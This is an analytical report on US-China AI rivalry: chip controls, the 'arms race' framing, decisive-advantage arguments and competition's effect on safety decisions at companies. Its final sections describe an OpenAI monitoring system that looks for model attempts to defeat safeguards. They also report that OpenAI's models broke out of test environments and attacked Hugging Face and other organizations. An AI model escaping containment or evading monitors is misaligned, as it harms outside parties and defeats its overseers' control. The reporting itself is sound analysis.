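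The evidence is weaker than it looks. Jin and colleagues inferred each developer's country from the time of day they were active, and counted hours 0 through 17 as China. If those hours are in Universal Time, as GitHub's public records are, the Chinese group covers 18 hours of the day, including most of Europe's working day and the morning on the American East Coast. The analysis of papers compares numbers of papers rather than shares, so China's lead in efficiency research could have grown just because its AI research as a whole grew. The researchers describe their results as associations and do not claim that the controls caused the changes.

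China's drive for self-reliance also began before the controls. Its government was promoting open collaboration in 2015 and set up a national chip fund years before 2022. Earlier research suggests that the controls may have strengthened Chinese companies' interest in domestic chips, but Huawei still makes too few to make up for the chips they can't buy.

Chinese labs could be more efficient and still progress more slowly, because American developers can adopt the methods they publish and run them on more chips. Anthropic adds that finding better methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. In the formula that Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt, progress depends on compute to the power 0.45. With equal research labour and an eleventh of the compute, China would progress at roughly a third of the American pace (11^−0.45 = 0.34), and the gap would grow by about eight months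 a year. The formula describes a single company's research and leaves out copying, so this only illustrates the difference that compute alone could make.

Epoch AI's estimates show no such widening. Chinese models were seven months behind on average from 2023 to 2025, and in early 2026 the best open-weight models were four months behind. Critics of the controls can take this as evidence that they failed, while supporters can answer that rented chips, smuggling and distillation offset their effect.

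The restrictions of late 2026 test the supporters' answer, but Washington and the American developers tightened access to chips and models at almost the same time. If the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to say how much the chip and model restrictions each contributed. The delay of GLM-5.5 is an early example. One person familiar with the model blames the safeguards for part of the delay so far and says the chip rule could add to it.

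## How the competition came to be called an arms race

American officials justify restricting China's access to chips by arguing that the United States must stay ahead in AI. Other Americans have given the same reason for selling China more chips, dropping safety rules and spending more on military AI. Both groups use an *arms race framing*, in which AI competition is a contest that one side must win and speed is the measure of success. Many say "race" or "war" rather than "arms race", but their reasoning is much the same.

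### From a Chinese plan to an American commission

In 2017, China's State Council (the country's cabinet) published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. That November, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told a security conference that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be better by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. His remarks open AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline from a research group critical of large technology companies. By Epoch AI's measure, Schmidt was wrong about 2025, when American models still set every record.

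Technology companies soon used the Chinese threat to argue against regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the US Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

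Yi-Ling Liu, who wrote that article, draws much of it from a forthcoming paper she co-wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. The article is a useful record of who said what, but its argument that the industry persuaded Washington to see AI as a race is the researchers' own conclusion, so it doesn't independently confirm their paper.

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, with Schmidt as chair and several members from the industry. In its final report in March 2021, less than four years after Schmidt's conference warning, the commission said that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment.

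### Two ways to win

The Biden administration tried to win by slowing China down. It introduced broad chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Its senior officials then became more concerned about AGI. Transformer describes three ideas that spread among policymakers: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and the first country to build it would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for lasting dominance over all rivals. If all three are true, delaying China by a few months could decide the contest, and lost chip sales hardly matter.

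Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his widely read 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity. Dario Amodei proposed in an essay that year that an "entente" of allied countries develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals.

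In January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of the AI data company Scale AI took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Trump's advisers shared the goal, but several doubted that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

If AGI is not close, a delay of a few months makes little difference to who wins. A country can win instead by getting the rest of the world to depend on its products. David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, wanted the world to run on "the American technology stack", including American chips, data storage and models. On this view, selling chips to China can help the United States win, because Chinese developers who can buy from Nvidia have less reason to build up Huawei. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes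 the shift to American technology companies looking abroad because controls on hardware had reached the limits of their profitability.

Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports a dispute over these policies that September. The administration was planning to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Amodei called the sales "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls but saw an opportunity to spread American technology. Senator Ted Cruz argued that beating China should come before regulation.

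The two administrations' policies overlapped more than one would expect from their arguments. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* points out that Biden's government also wanted wide use of AI and faster construction of data centres. Trump's Commerce Department introduced the November 2026 rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. People who agree that the United States must win can disagree about what winning means, so the same framing can support either chip policy.

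The idea of a race is harder to reconcile with slowing down. On September 13, 2026, Trump said that the United States was leading China and that whoever wins the AI race "wins" (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to be accountable for what they create, but he also stressed staying ahead of China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports Johnson's and Bessent's statements. Both articles appeared in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which took the American statements from Reuters and Axios.

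### How developers explain their own speed

Developers use the arms race framing to explain why they can't slow down. They argue that somebody will build very powerful AI, that China will do it first if American companies hold back, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one. They therefore present going fast as a way to reduce danger.

By 2017, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said the company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. In its 2025 comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI named China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes similar language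 from Anthropic, which warned of China's efforts to build powerful AI with military as well as civilian uses, and from Google, which described a "global AI competition".

When researchers called for a pause in 2023, Senator Mike Rounds and Shyam Sankar, a senior executive at the defence software company Palantir, responded with the same reasoning, saying that a pause would help China.

In September 2026, Amodei asked companies to slow down, but only as far as the United States could do so without losing its lead over China. He also wanted tighter controls on chips and distillation, which would protect that lead. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down too.

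The China argument can justify the speed needed to stay ahead of Chinese developers, but not the extra speed needed to beat another American company. If Chinese models are four to seven months behind, American developers could all delay by a few weeks and still lead. A company that slows down alone will probably fall behind its American rivals first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh describing the race to AGI as mainly a race among American companies.

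### How common the framing is

To measure the use of this framing, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs from 2012 to 2019. The number of articles describing AI development as a race grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan. Most of the articles describing a race used the idea to explain events, while a growing share used it to call for action or criticized it. In the United States, the people most often associated with calls for action came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

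CSET then ran a much larger search. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, searched 7.9 million articles from 325 US news sources between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They counted four ways of describing the technology:

| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
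| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four frames, and in 2020 it was used almost as often as the other three combined. But over the whole period through 2020, it appeared in only about 1.4% of American news articles about AI, and more than 95% used none of the four frames.

The true figure could be higher, because the search counted an article only if a term such as "arms race" or "rivalry" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI, and so would have missed articles that developed the idea less directly. It could also be lower, because the search included competition between businesses. PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, supplied 380 of the 1,702 uses, more than any other source. CSET itself has links to this history. According to Transformer, citing Wired, several people who did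 key work on Biden's chip controls had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office.

Both counts end before ChatGPT's release, and the studies that cover later years are qualitative. AI Now's timeline has about 50 entries from 2017 to 2023, with statements from technology executives, senators, generals and the heads of the CIA and FBI. Many of the statements oppose antitrust or privacy laws. But AI Now chose the entries by hand, so the timeline can't show how common such statements were. Some entries don't mention a race, and some dates are unreliable. The timeline puts the national security commission's final report in May 2021, but Hendrix (2021) wrote in *AI and National Security* on April 9 that the commission had released it in March.

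McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* examines the anti-Chinese side of this rhetoric. McInerney collected the material in 2022 and 2023 while working on AI Now's timeline, so the study and the timeline overlap. The articles came from eight daily Google alerts for terms such as "AI arms race" and "China US tech competition", and McInerney picked relevant ones for close reading. These search terms guaranteed that much of the material would be about rivalry with China.

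McInerney finds that American speakers often describe a dispute between governments as a clash of civilizations. One commentator credited China's advantage in data partly to Confucian culture, and a US Air Force general linked the ethics of American military AI to a "Judeo-Christian society". McInerney connects such language to older fears of Asian power, including the American panic over Japanese industry in the 1980s, and argues that it makes Chinese people look like extensions of the Chinese state. The quotations show that this rhetoric exists at senior levels, but not how much of the talk of an AI race is racial or whether it has changed how anyone treats Chinese Americans.

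*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzed 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Leach found three themes that industry witnesses often raised and senators took up: AI would bring enormous benefits, its development was inevitable, and American companies were building it in line with American values and interests. Leach calls the last theme "AI nationalism". Nvidia's chief scientist, for example, asked senators to weigh security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead", and Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party.

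AI nationalism includes claims about free markets and small businesses as well as the idea of a race. Leach doesn't count how often each theme came up, and says that ten of 16 witnesses came from industry, although the paper's list has 21 people. In the hearings, both politicians and companies used national rivalry to discuss regulation, but this evidence isn't enough to show whether rivalry was their main way of thinking about AI.

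### How Chinese officials and state media describe it

Chinese officials and state media present the American framing of the competition as a sign of anxiety and an excuse to contain China. Asked about the American debate over slowing down, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in September 2026 that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served no one's interest. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, told the Global Times that concern about China was pushing safety and long-term risks aside in American policy. He warned that a winner-takes-all approach would make it harder to agree on common rules.

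The experts Qi interviewed saw little difference between Amodei's call to slow down and Johnson's refusal. The industry analyst Ma Jihua said that both were attempts to preserve an American lead, and that no company would really slow down because each wanted the others to. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety argument a story companies tell to protect their interests. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, blamed zero-sum thinking, in which Americans assume other countries would treat them as they would treat others.

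A state newspaper chose to print these views, so they are good evidence of the official line but weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think privately. Qi's article rejects zero-sum competition, but it also cites Stanford's low estimate of how far China lags as a reason for American anxiety.

Some people in China object to the framing for a different reason. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the American think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when Trump's Action Plan came out in 2025. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line, which describes a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

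### Interest and belief

Many people who promote the race gain from it. Palantir won up to $10 billion in Pentagon contracts and Scale AI won $249 million while their executives were warning about China. After publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. In 2021, twelve former security officials wrote that American antitrust law would help China, and a week later the press reported their ties to large technology companies. Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* cites a Wired report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat.

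A financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the speaker is lying. Someone who believed Aschenbrenner's essay would buy the same shares as someone who only hoped that others would believe it. Wang's testimony to Congress on the need to compete with China can't have won Scale AI its $249 million deal, because the deal dates from 2022 and he testified in 2023.

Liu's article contains no direct evidence that Altman or Zuckerberg disbelieved their public warnings, such as a private message contradicting them. The closest evidence is an official's conclusion that Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project "was just being used as a sales pitch". This suggests the claim was poorly supported, but Altman could still have believed it. Zuckerberg's behaviour is even weaker evidence. He jogged around Tiananmen Square two years before his testimony in an effort to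 win over the Chinese government, but he could have changed his mind before he testified.

There is also some evidence of sincerity. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that China came up in every background conversation they had with Biden's senior officials. The officials knew they were talking to journalists, but their private emphasis matched their public policy. Su's support for controls on AMD's most advanced chips is also evidence of sincerity, because those controls cost her company sales. In a review of research on the idea of an "AI cold war", He and Heeks attribute the idea largely to officials and policy commentators who see AI as essential to national security. The critics they cite add that the idea serves technology companies and defence contractors, though someone who benefits from it can also believe it.

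The framing can affect China even if its American promoters don't believe it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that people associated with the United States created almost all of the story of a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). But the paper warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted.

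## Whether "arms race" is an accurate description

In an arms race, rival states build weapons in response to each other. James Lewis, a fellow at the American think tank CEPA, cites the European naval competition that began in the late 19th century, rearmament in the 1930s and the nuclear build-up of the 1950s and 1960s. Anyone could tell roughly who was ahead by counting battleships, missiles or bombs. Lewis thinks AI fits this pattern badly because it is software, not a weapon, companies develop it mainly for profit, and nobody agrees on what to count.

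*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes between people racing and incentives that make racing wise. Chess champions might play furiously at a tournament where all the prizes are for checkers, but they would be making a mistake. Everyone is hurrying to develop AI, but whether "arms race" is accurate also depends on what they stand to gain by racing.

### The case for it

AI already has military uses. According to Anthropic's *2028* paper, Chinese armed forces buy commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and help with cyberattacks. Chinese strategists see AI as a way to catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it.

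The idea of a decisive strategic advantage raises the stakes much further. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sets out how its believers expect a small lead to become decisive:

1. AI takes over most AI research, so progress no longer depends on human researchers, and the gap between the leader and everyone else widens.
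2. The leader uses its AI to design weapons, run huge drone swarms, disable enemy networks and expand its factories.
3. The leader becomes able to disarm its rivals at little cost, and forces them to stop their own AI programmes by threat or attack.

Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* essay, that a lead of "mere months" could be enough to give a decisive advantage, even against nuclear weapons.

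If one country could gain that much power, it would matter greatly which one did. As Transformer summarizes Amodei's 2024 "entente" proposal, allied democracies would get ahead and then offer authoritarian countries a choice between becoming democracies that share in AI's economic benefits and facing a superior AI-equipped military. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position democracies held when the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's political preferences.

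Anthropic's *2028* paper gives the argument in its most developed form. Its main premises are:

- By 2028, AI will probably be powerful enough to automate repression and shift the military balance.
- The political systems that produce the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use everywhere.
- The Chinese Communist Party would use a lead for repression and military advantage, as it already uses facial recognition in Xinjiang.
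- Chinese developers have the talent to compete but not the chips, and they keep up through smuggled or rented chips and distillation.

Anthropic concludes that the United States and its allies should cut off these routes now, which might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In its good scenario for 2028, China does not reach American developers' latest abilities until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set the rules. In the bad scenario, Chinese models are a few months behind but cheap enough to spread through poorer countries, and Chinese hackers have entered critical infrastructure in most of the world.

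The gap between the United States and China is also a few months today, so the bad scenario requires only that the United States fail to widen its lead, not that China finish first.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes several of these premises in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that the date has now moved to 2028. Anthropic also says a government could deploy new military capabilities in "weeks, not years", but Ding's research found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He doubts that China would adopt equally good models faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

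Ding's history is more convincing for drones, which need factories and trained units, than for cyberattacks, which need neither. With access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. This work was defensive, but an attacker could put such a model to use just as quickly. Ding also says little about recursive self-improvement, which is the main reason to think AI might spread differently from electricity.

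### A race with no finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson reject the idea of an AI race. They argue that the space race ended with a landing on the Moon but that AI competition has no such end point. Weapons developed in one country have usually spread to others with the means to build them. A country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into lasting submission.

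Anthropic partly agrees. Its *2028* paper warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and describes an ongoing contest over the best models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad and political stability. But the nuclear arms race had no finish line either, so the objection is a good argument against the idea of winning but a weaker one against the term "arms race".

Recursive self-improvement might give the AI race a finish line. Arbel and Tokson reply that technologies usually bring diminishing returns and that hardware, industrial capacity and electricity would limit the leader. They say a durable lead would require exponential growth.

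In fact it would require more than that. Suppose the time horizon of both countries' models doubles every 3.6 months, METR's latest figure, and China is six months behind. The American horizon is then

2^(6/3.6) = 3.2 times as long

this year, next year and every year after. The ratio increases only if each doubling takes less time than the one before, or if the leader's doublings are faster because it has more chips. If growth slows down, the ratio shrinks. Even in an explosion of progress, a rival on the same path would reach each stage six months later unless the leader stopped it.

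A decisive advantage would therefore depend on very fast progress and on the leader's willingness to use or threaten force before its rival caught up. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, likewise notes that a country with a large lead could interfere with its adversaries' AI development.

No one knows whether that would work against a nuclear power. Some analysts fear that superintelligent AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would thwart even a superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems aren't connected to networks.

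A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that Chinese developers will build superintelligence soon after American developers do, as other countries followed the United States with the atomic bomb. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use that monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence is a bigger advantage than a few early atomic bombs. That may be true, but the precedent shows that a government can be the only one with a powerful weapon and still not use it to gain permanent control.

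### Whether rivals can copy a lead

Arbel and Tokson also argue that a leader who speeds up helps its rivals speed up too. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek's R1 quickly followed OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama, and Meta then reportedly assembled teams to work out DeepSeek's methods. In a real race between governments, spying would probably spread knowledge even faster.

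Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept leads in extreme ultraviolet lithography and stealth aircraft for decades. They explain that these leads depend on factories, enormous investment and practical skills that nobody can copy from a document, whereas AI advances spread through papers, products and staff who change jobs.

That explanation works for AI methods but not for AI chips, which China struggles to make partly because it lacks extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The American lead in AI therefore depends partly on lithography, a technology from another industry. The lead in chip-making has lasted for years, much longer than the few months a developer may gain from a new training method.

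Chips may also become more important as AI improves, because the more research AI does, the more a country can use its chips as extra researchers. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, and argues that this is its real advantage, rather than a research lead of a few months.

Greenblatt's formula for research progress implies that China, with as many human researchers as the United States but a ninth of the compute, would progress at roughly 37% of the American pace (9^−0.45). If AI did all the research, the amount of labour would also depend on compute, and China's pace would fall to roughly a ninth of America's, or 11%.

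This calculation leaves out copying, which would help China catch up no matter how the leader made its discoveries. It also treats American compute as a single pool, although competing companies own it. Parrack considers the possibility that China would pool its chips and the United States could not.

In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden White House adviser now at Anthropic, estimates that American models are six to nine months ahead and would be about 18 months ahead without distillation. By his estimate, copying removes between half and two thirds of the lead. Anthropic has an interest in stronger action against distillation, but the estimate also supports Arbel and Tokson, because it implies that the leader's own products keep its rivals close.

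### What China wants from AI

A race needs at least two competitors who want the same prize. The Chinese government's plans, which are the best public evidence of its aims, mostly describe using AI throughout the economy.

China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Like the Internet+ initiative of 2015, it aims to apply a new technology across many industries, and its most urgent goals are to strengthen the economy and deal with demographic problems. China's chief economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

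China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" (AGI). Transformer reads this as a sign that the government has not settled on any approach. The wording may also be less dramatic in Chinese, where the usual term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI".

The Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralize compute, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI. This is weaker evidence than the plans, because competing companies own most of the compute in the United States too, so by the same test the American government isn't racing for AGI either. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that Washington has since let Nvidia sell its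 H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government in a desperate race would be unlikely to do.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious about AGI than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said their companies are pursuing it, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. Transformer argues that their spending doesn't match their ambitions, since Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But Zhipu is a startup, and Alibaba's much larger budget is enough for serious work on AGI.

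Chinese experts also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will be enough. He and the computer scientist Andrew Yao think AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If so, China's investment in robots would be part of the pursuit of AGI rather than an alternative to it.

Anthropic reads the AI+ Initiative differently. It treats adoption as one front of the competition, so it sees a plan to spread AI through factories and government offices as an attempt to win on that front. Both readings can be correct, because China can compete hard for economic and military strength without trying to be first to superintelligence.

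A government may also have plans it hasn't made public, and it can change its mind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) concludes that no race to AGI is under way. They and Matthew Rendall reach a similar conclusion in the *Triple Risk* paper, which notes that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. There are small signs of movement toward such controls. For example, Chinese authorities have advised the country's AI leaders not to travel to the United States, partly for fear that they would be pressed for confidential information.

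### How the description could make itself true

Even a false description can change how governments behave. In a *security dilemma*, steps that one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind, and both end up less secure. If Washington restricts chip sales to protect itself, Beijing may see the restrictions as an attempt to hold China down, and invest heavily in its own chip industry. Washington may then take that spending as proof that China wants to dominate. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" of this kind as already under way, and warns that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, perhaps around Taiwan.

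Ó hÉigeartaigh applies this reasoning to the story of the race itself, which he calls "the most dangerous fiction". He argues that the strong version of the story is untrue because the Chinese government is not trying to win a race to superintelligence. But Americans who believe it have a reason to go faster and to avoid agreements with China. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is racing for lasting dominance, they may decide that they have to race as well. He accepts that AI might one day let whoever is ahead keep that advantage indefinitely, but his claim is about what China is doing now.

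China, however, announced its own goal of world leadership in AI in 2017, and American talk of a race followed. Calling the rivalry a security dilemma also assumes that both sides mainly want to be safe. If Anthropic is right about how the Chinese government would use a lead, American restraint would remove one cause of the rivalry but not the threat from a Chinese lead. If talk of a race does create one, calling it a fiction will no longer help, because each country will have real reasons to fear the other.

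There is better evidence that China reacts to American policy than that it reacts to American language. China has answered chip controls with countermeasures, but the evidence that it reacts to language is largely anecdotal, such as the complaint Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai about the opening line of Trump's Action Plan.

The danger increases if a government comes to believe that its rival is close to a decisive advantage. *Triple Risk* notes that states with that fear have started preventive wars in the past. It doubts that this would happen here, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) warns that the overwhelming lead Amodei wants could make China think it has little time left to act. Anthropic expects a large lead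 to deter aggression and make China more willing to cooperate. Both effects are possible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether China thinks it can still catch up.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing contradicts itself. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage should also expect a threatened rival to consider war, and should worry that hurried developers will lose control of the technology. The paper therefore calls the situation a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers that nobody races and speeds up only because it doubts the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If this is right, restraint would be the better choice for a side that had reliable information that its rival was holding back.

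Their argument depends on how likely developers are to lose control. Amodei takes that risk seriously, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he also repeats the warning that China could dominate democracies militarily if it took the lead. Bauschard objects that Amodei treats AI as something that might escape human control when he writes about safety but assumes it will stay obedient when he writes about China. Even if the race is real, it may be a mistake, and Grace compares it to a city hurrying to pull in a wooden horse before its enemies can, without knowing whether the horse contains treasure or soldiers.

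### What 2026 changes

METR found that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes recursive self-improvement less speculative. This strengthens the first step in the argument for a decisive advantage, but it doesn't show that a lead grows by itself. If leads did grow that way, one of the American leaders should be pulling away from the others, but OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level on Epoch AI's index in November. The effect may be too recent to show, or hidden in unreleased models, but the published results so far look more like close competition among several developers than a growing lead for one.

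Faster progress makes a given lag more important, because the same number of months corresponds to a larger gap in what models can do. In early 2025, METR estimated that time horizons were doubling every seven months, so a model seven months behind had half the leader's horizon. With the current doubling time of 3.6 months, a model with the same lag has about a quarter of the leader's horizon.

That is a reason to take a lead of several months seriously, particularly in cybersecurity. But Chinese developers have repeatedly reached the American level within about a year, so such a lead is not evidence of lasting dominance. The November chip rule may lengthen the lag, but even the 24 months Anthropic hopes for would be half as long as the American monopoly on the atomic bomb.

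### Which contest earns the name

The military contest comes closest to being an arms race. The American and Chinese armed forces are acquiring AI for weapons and cyber operations with each other in mind, and Chinese strategists openly measure themselves against the United States. Arbel and Tokson note that Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. The arms in this race are drones, targeting systems and tools for breaking into networks. A frontier model can improve all of them, but a lead in models is not enough to predict who would win a war, since drones also require factories, minerals, energy and trained people.

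"Race" is a good description of what the companies are doing, since they respond to each other within weeks and make money by being ahead. But "arms race" is inaccurate because they compete mainly for customers and capital, and a company that falls behind can recover with its next model.

The broader contest between the American and Chinese states doesn't yet fit either name. The two governments are rivals, but China's published plans focus more on using AI widely than on building superintelligence quickly, and the United States still sells China some advanced chips. This could change quickly if either government believed, rightly or wrongly, that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. It would then have reason to take over its leading developers' work and treat their models as weapons.

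## What competition does to safety decisions inside companies

Rivalry can affect how much compute and staff a company gives to safety, how long it tests a model, when it releases the model and what it promises in writing. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns OpenAI. Its executives put release dates ahead of employees' warnings before its models attacked outside organizations. After the attacks, the company accepted delays and held back a model. Rivalry explains part of this behaviour, as do fast growth, overconfidence and the difficulty of containing the models.

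### How experts rate the danger

Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read each other's answers and may then revise their own. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race to deploy AI for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

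The experts gave competitive dynamics and dangerous AI capabilities the highest average severity rating, 3.49 each on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competition would cause catastrophic harm within five years if no new measures were taken against AI risks. With practical countermeasures, their estimate fell to between 5% and 10%.

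"Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, a much lower bar. Adding the percentages for different risks would also count some harm twice, because competition causes much of its harm by making other dangers, such as cyberattacks, more likely. Many of the study's co-authors served on the panel, and the co-authors include people who write about AI races, such as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Trout. Experts who study a problem may rate it higher than others would.

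### What safety work costs

OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new safety monitoring system uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitors. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a short piece of text). They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which check for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI said it would not charge customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

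With a fixed number of chips, a 20% overhead leaves 83% as much compute for the monitored work (1 ÷ 1.2). By Greenblatt's formula, a company that monitored all its research this way would progress about 8% more slowly (0.83^0.45 = 0.92), losing about one month of progress a year. The real loss should be smaller, because the system covers only part of OpenAI's research. A month a year is a modest delay to accept for catching dangerous behaviour, but it could lose a company first place when the leading American models are as close as they were in November.

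The 20% overhead is relative to the compute being monitored, so it is not the share of OpenAI's total compute that goes to safety. If a quarter of the company's compute were monitored, for example, the overhead would add 5% to the total.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports, citing one unnamed source, that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. That is a large shift, but production engineers are only part of the workforce. Better security also protects trade secrets from rivals, so a company would want some of it for purely competitive reasons. Safety's share of a budget depends heavily on whether it includes security, monitoring and legal compliance, or only research into making models behave as intended.

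### Warnings before the attack

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no new precautions. The New York Times, which saw the messages, published its report on September 29, and Business Standard reprinted it as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

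OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organizations. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which models used tools, which supports part of the employees' complaint.

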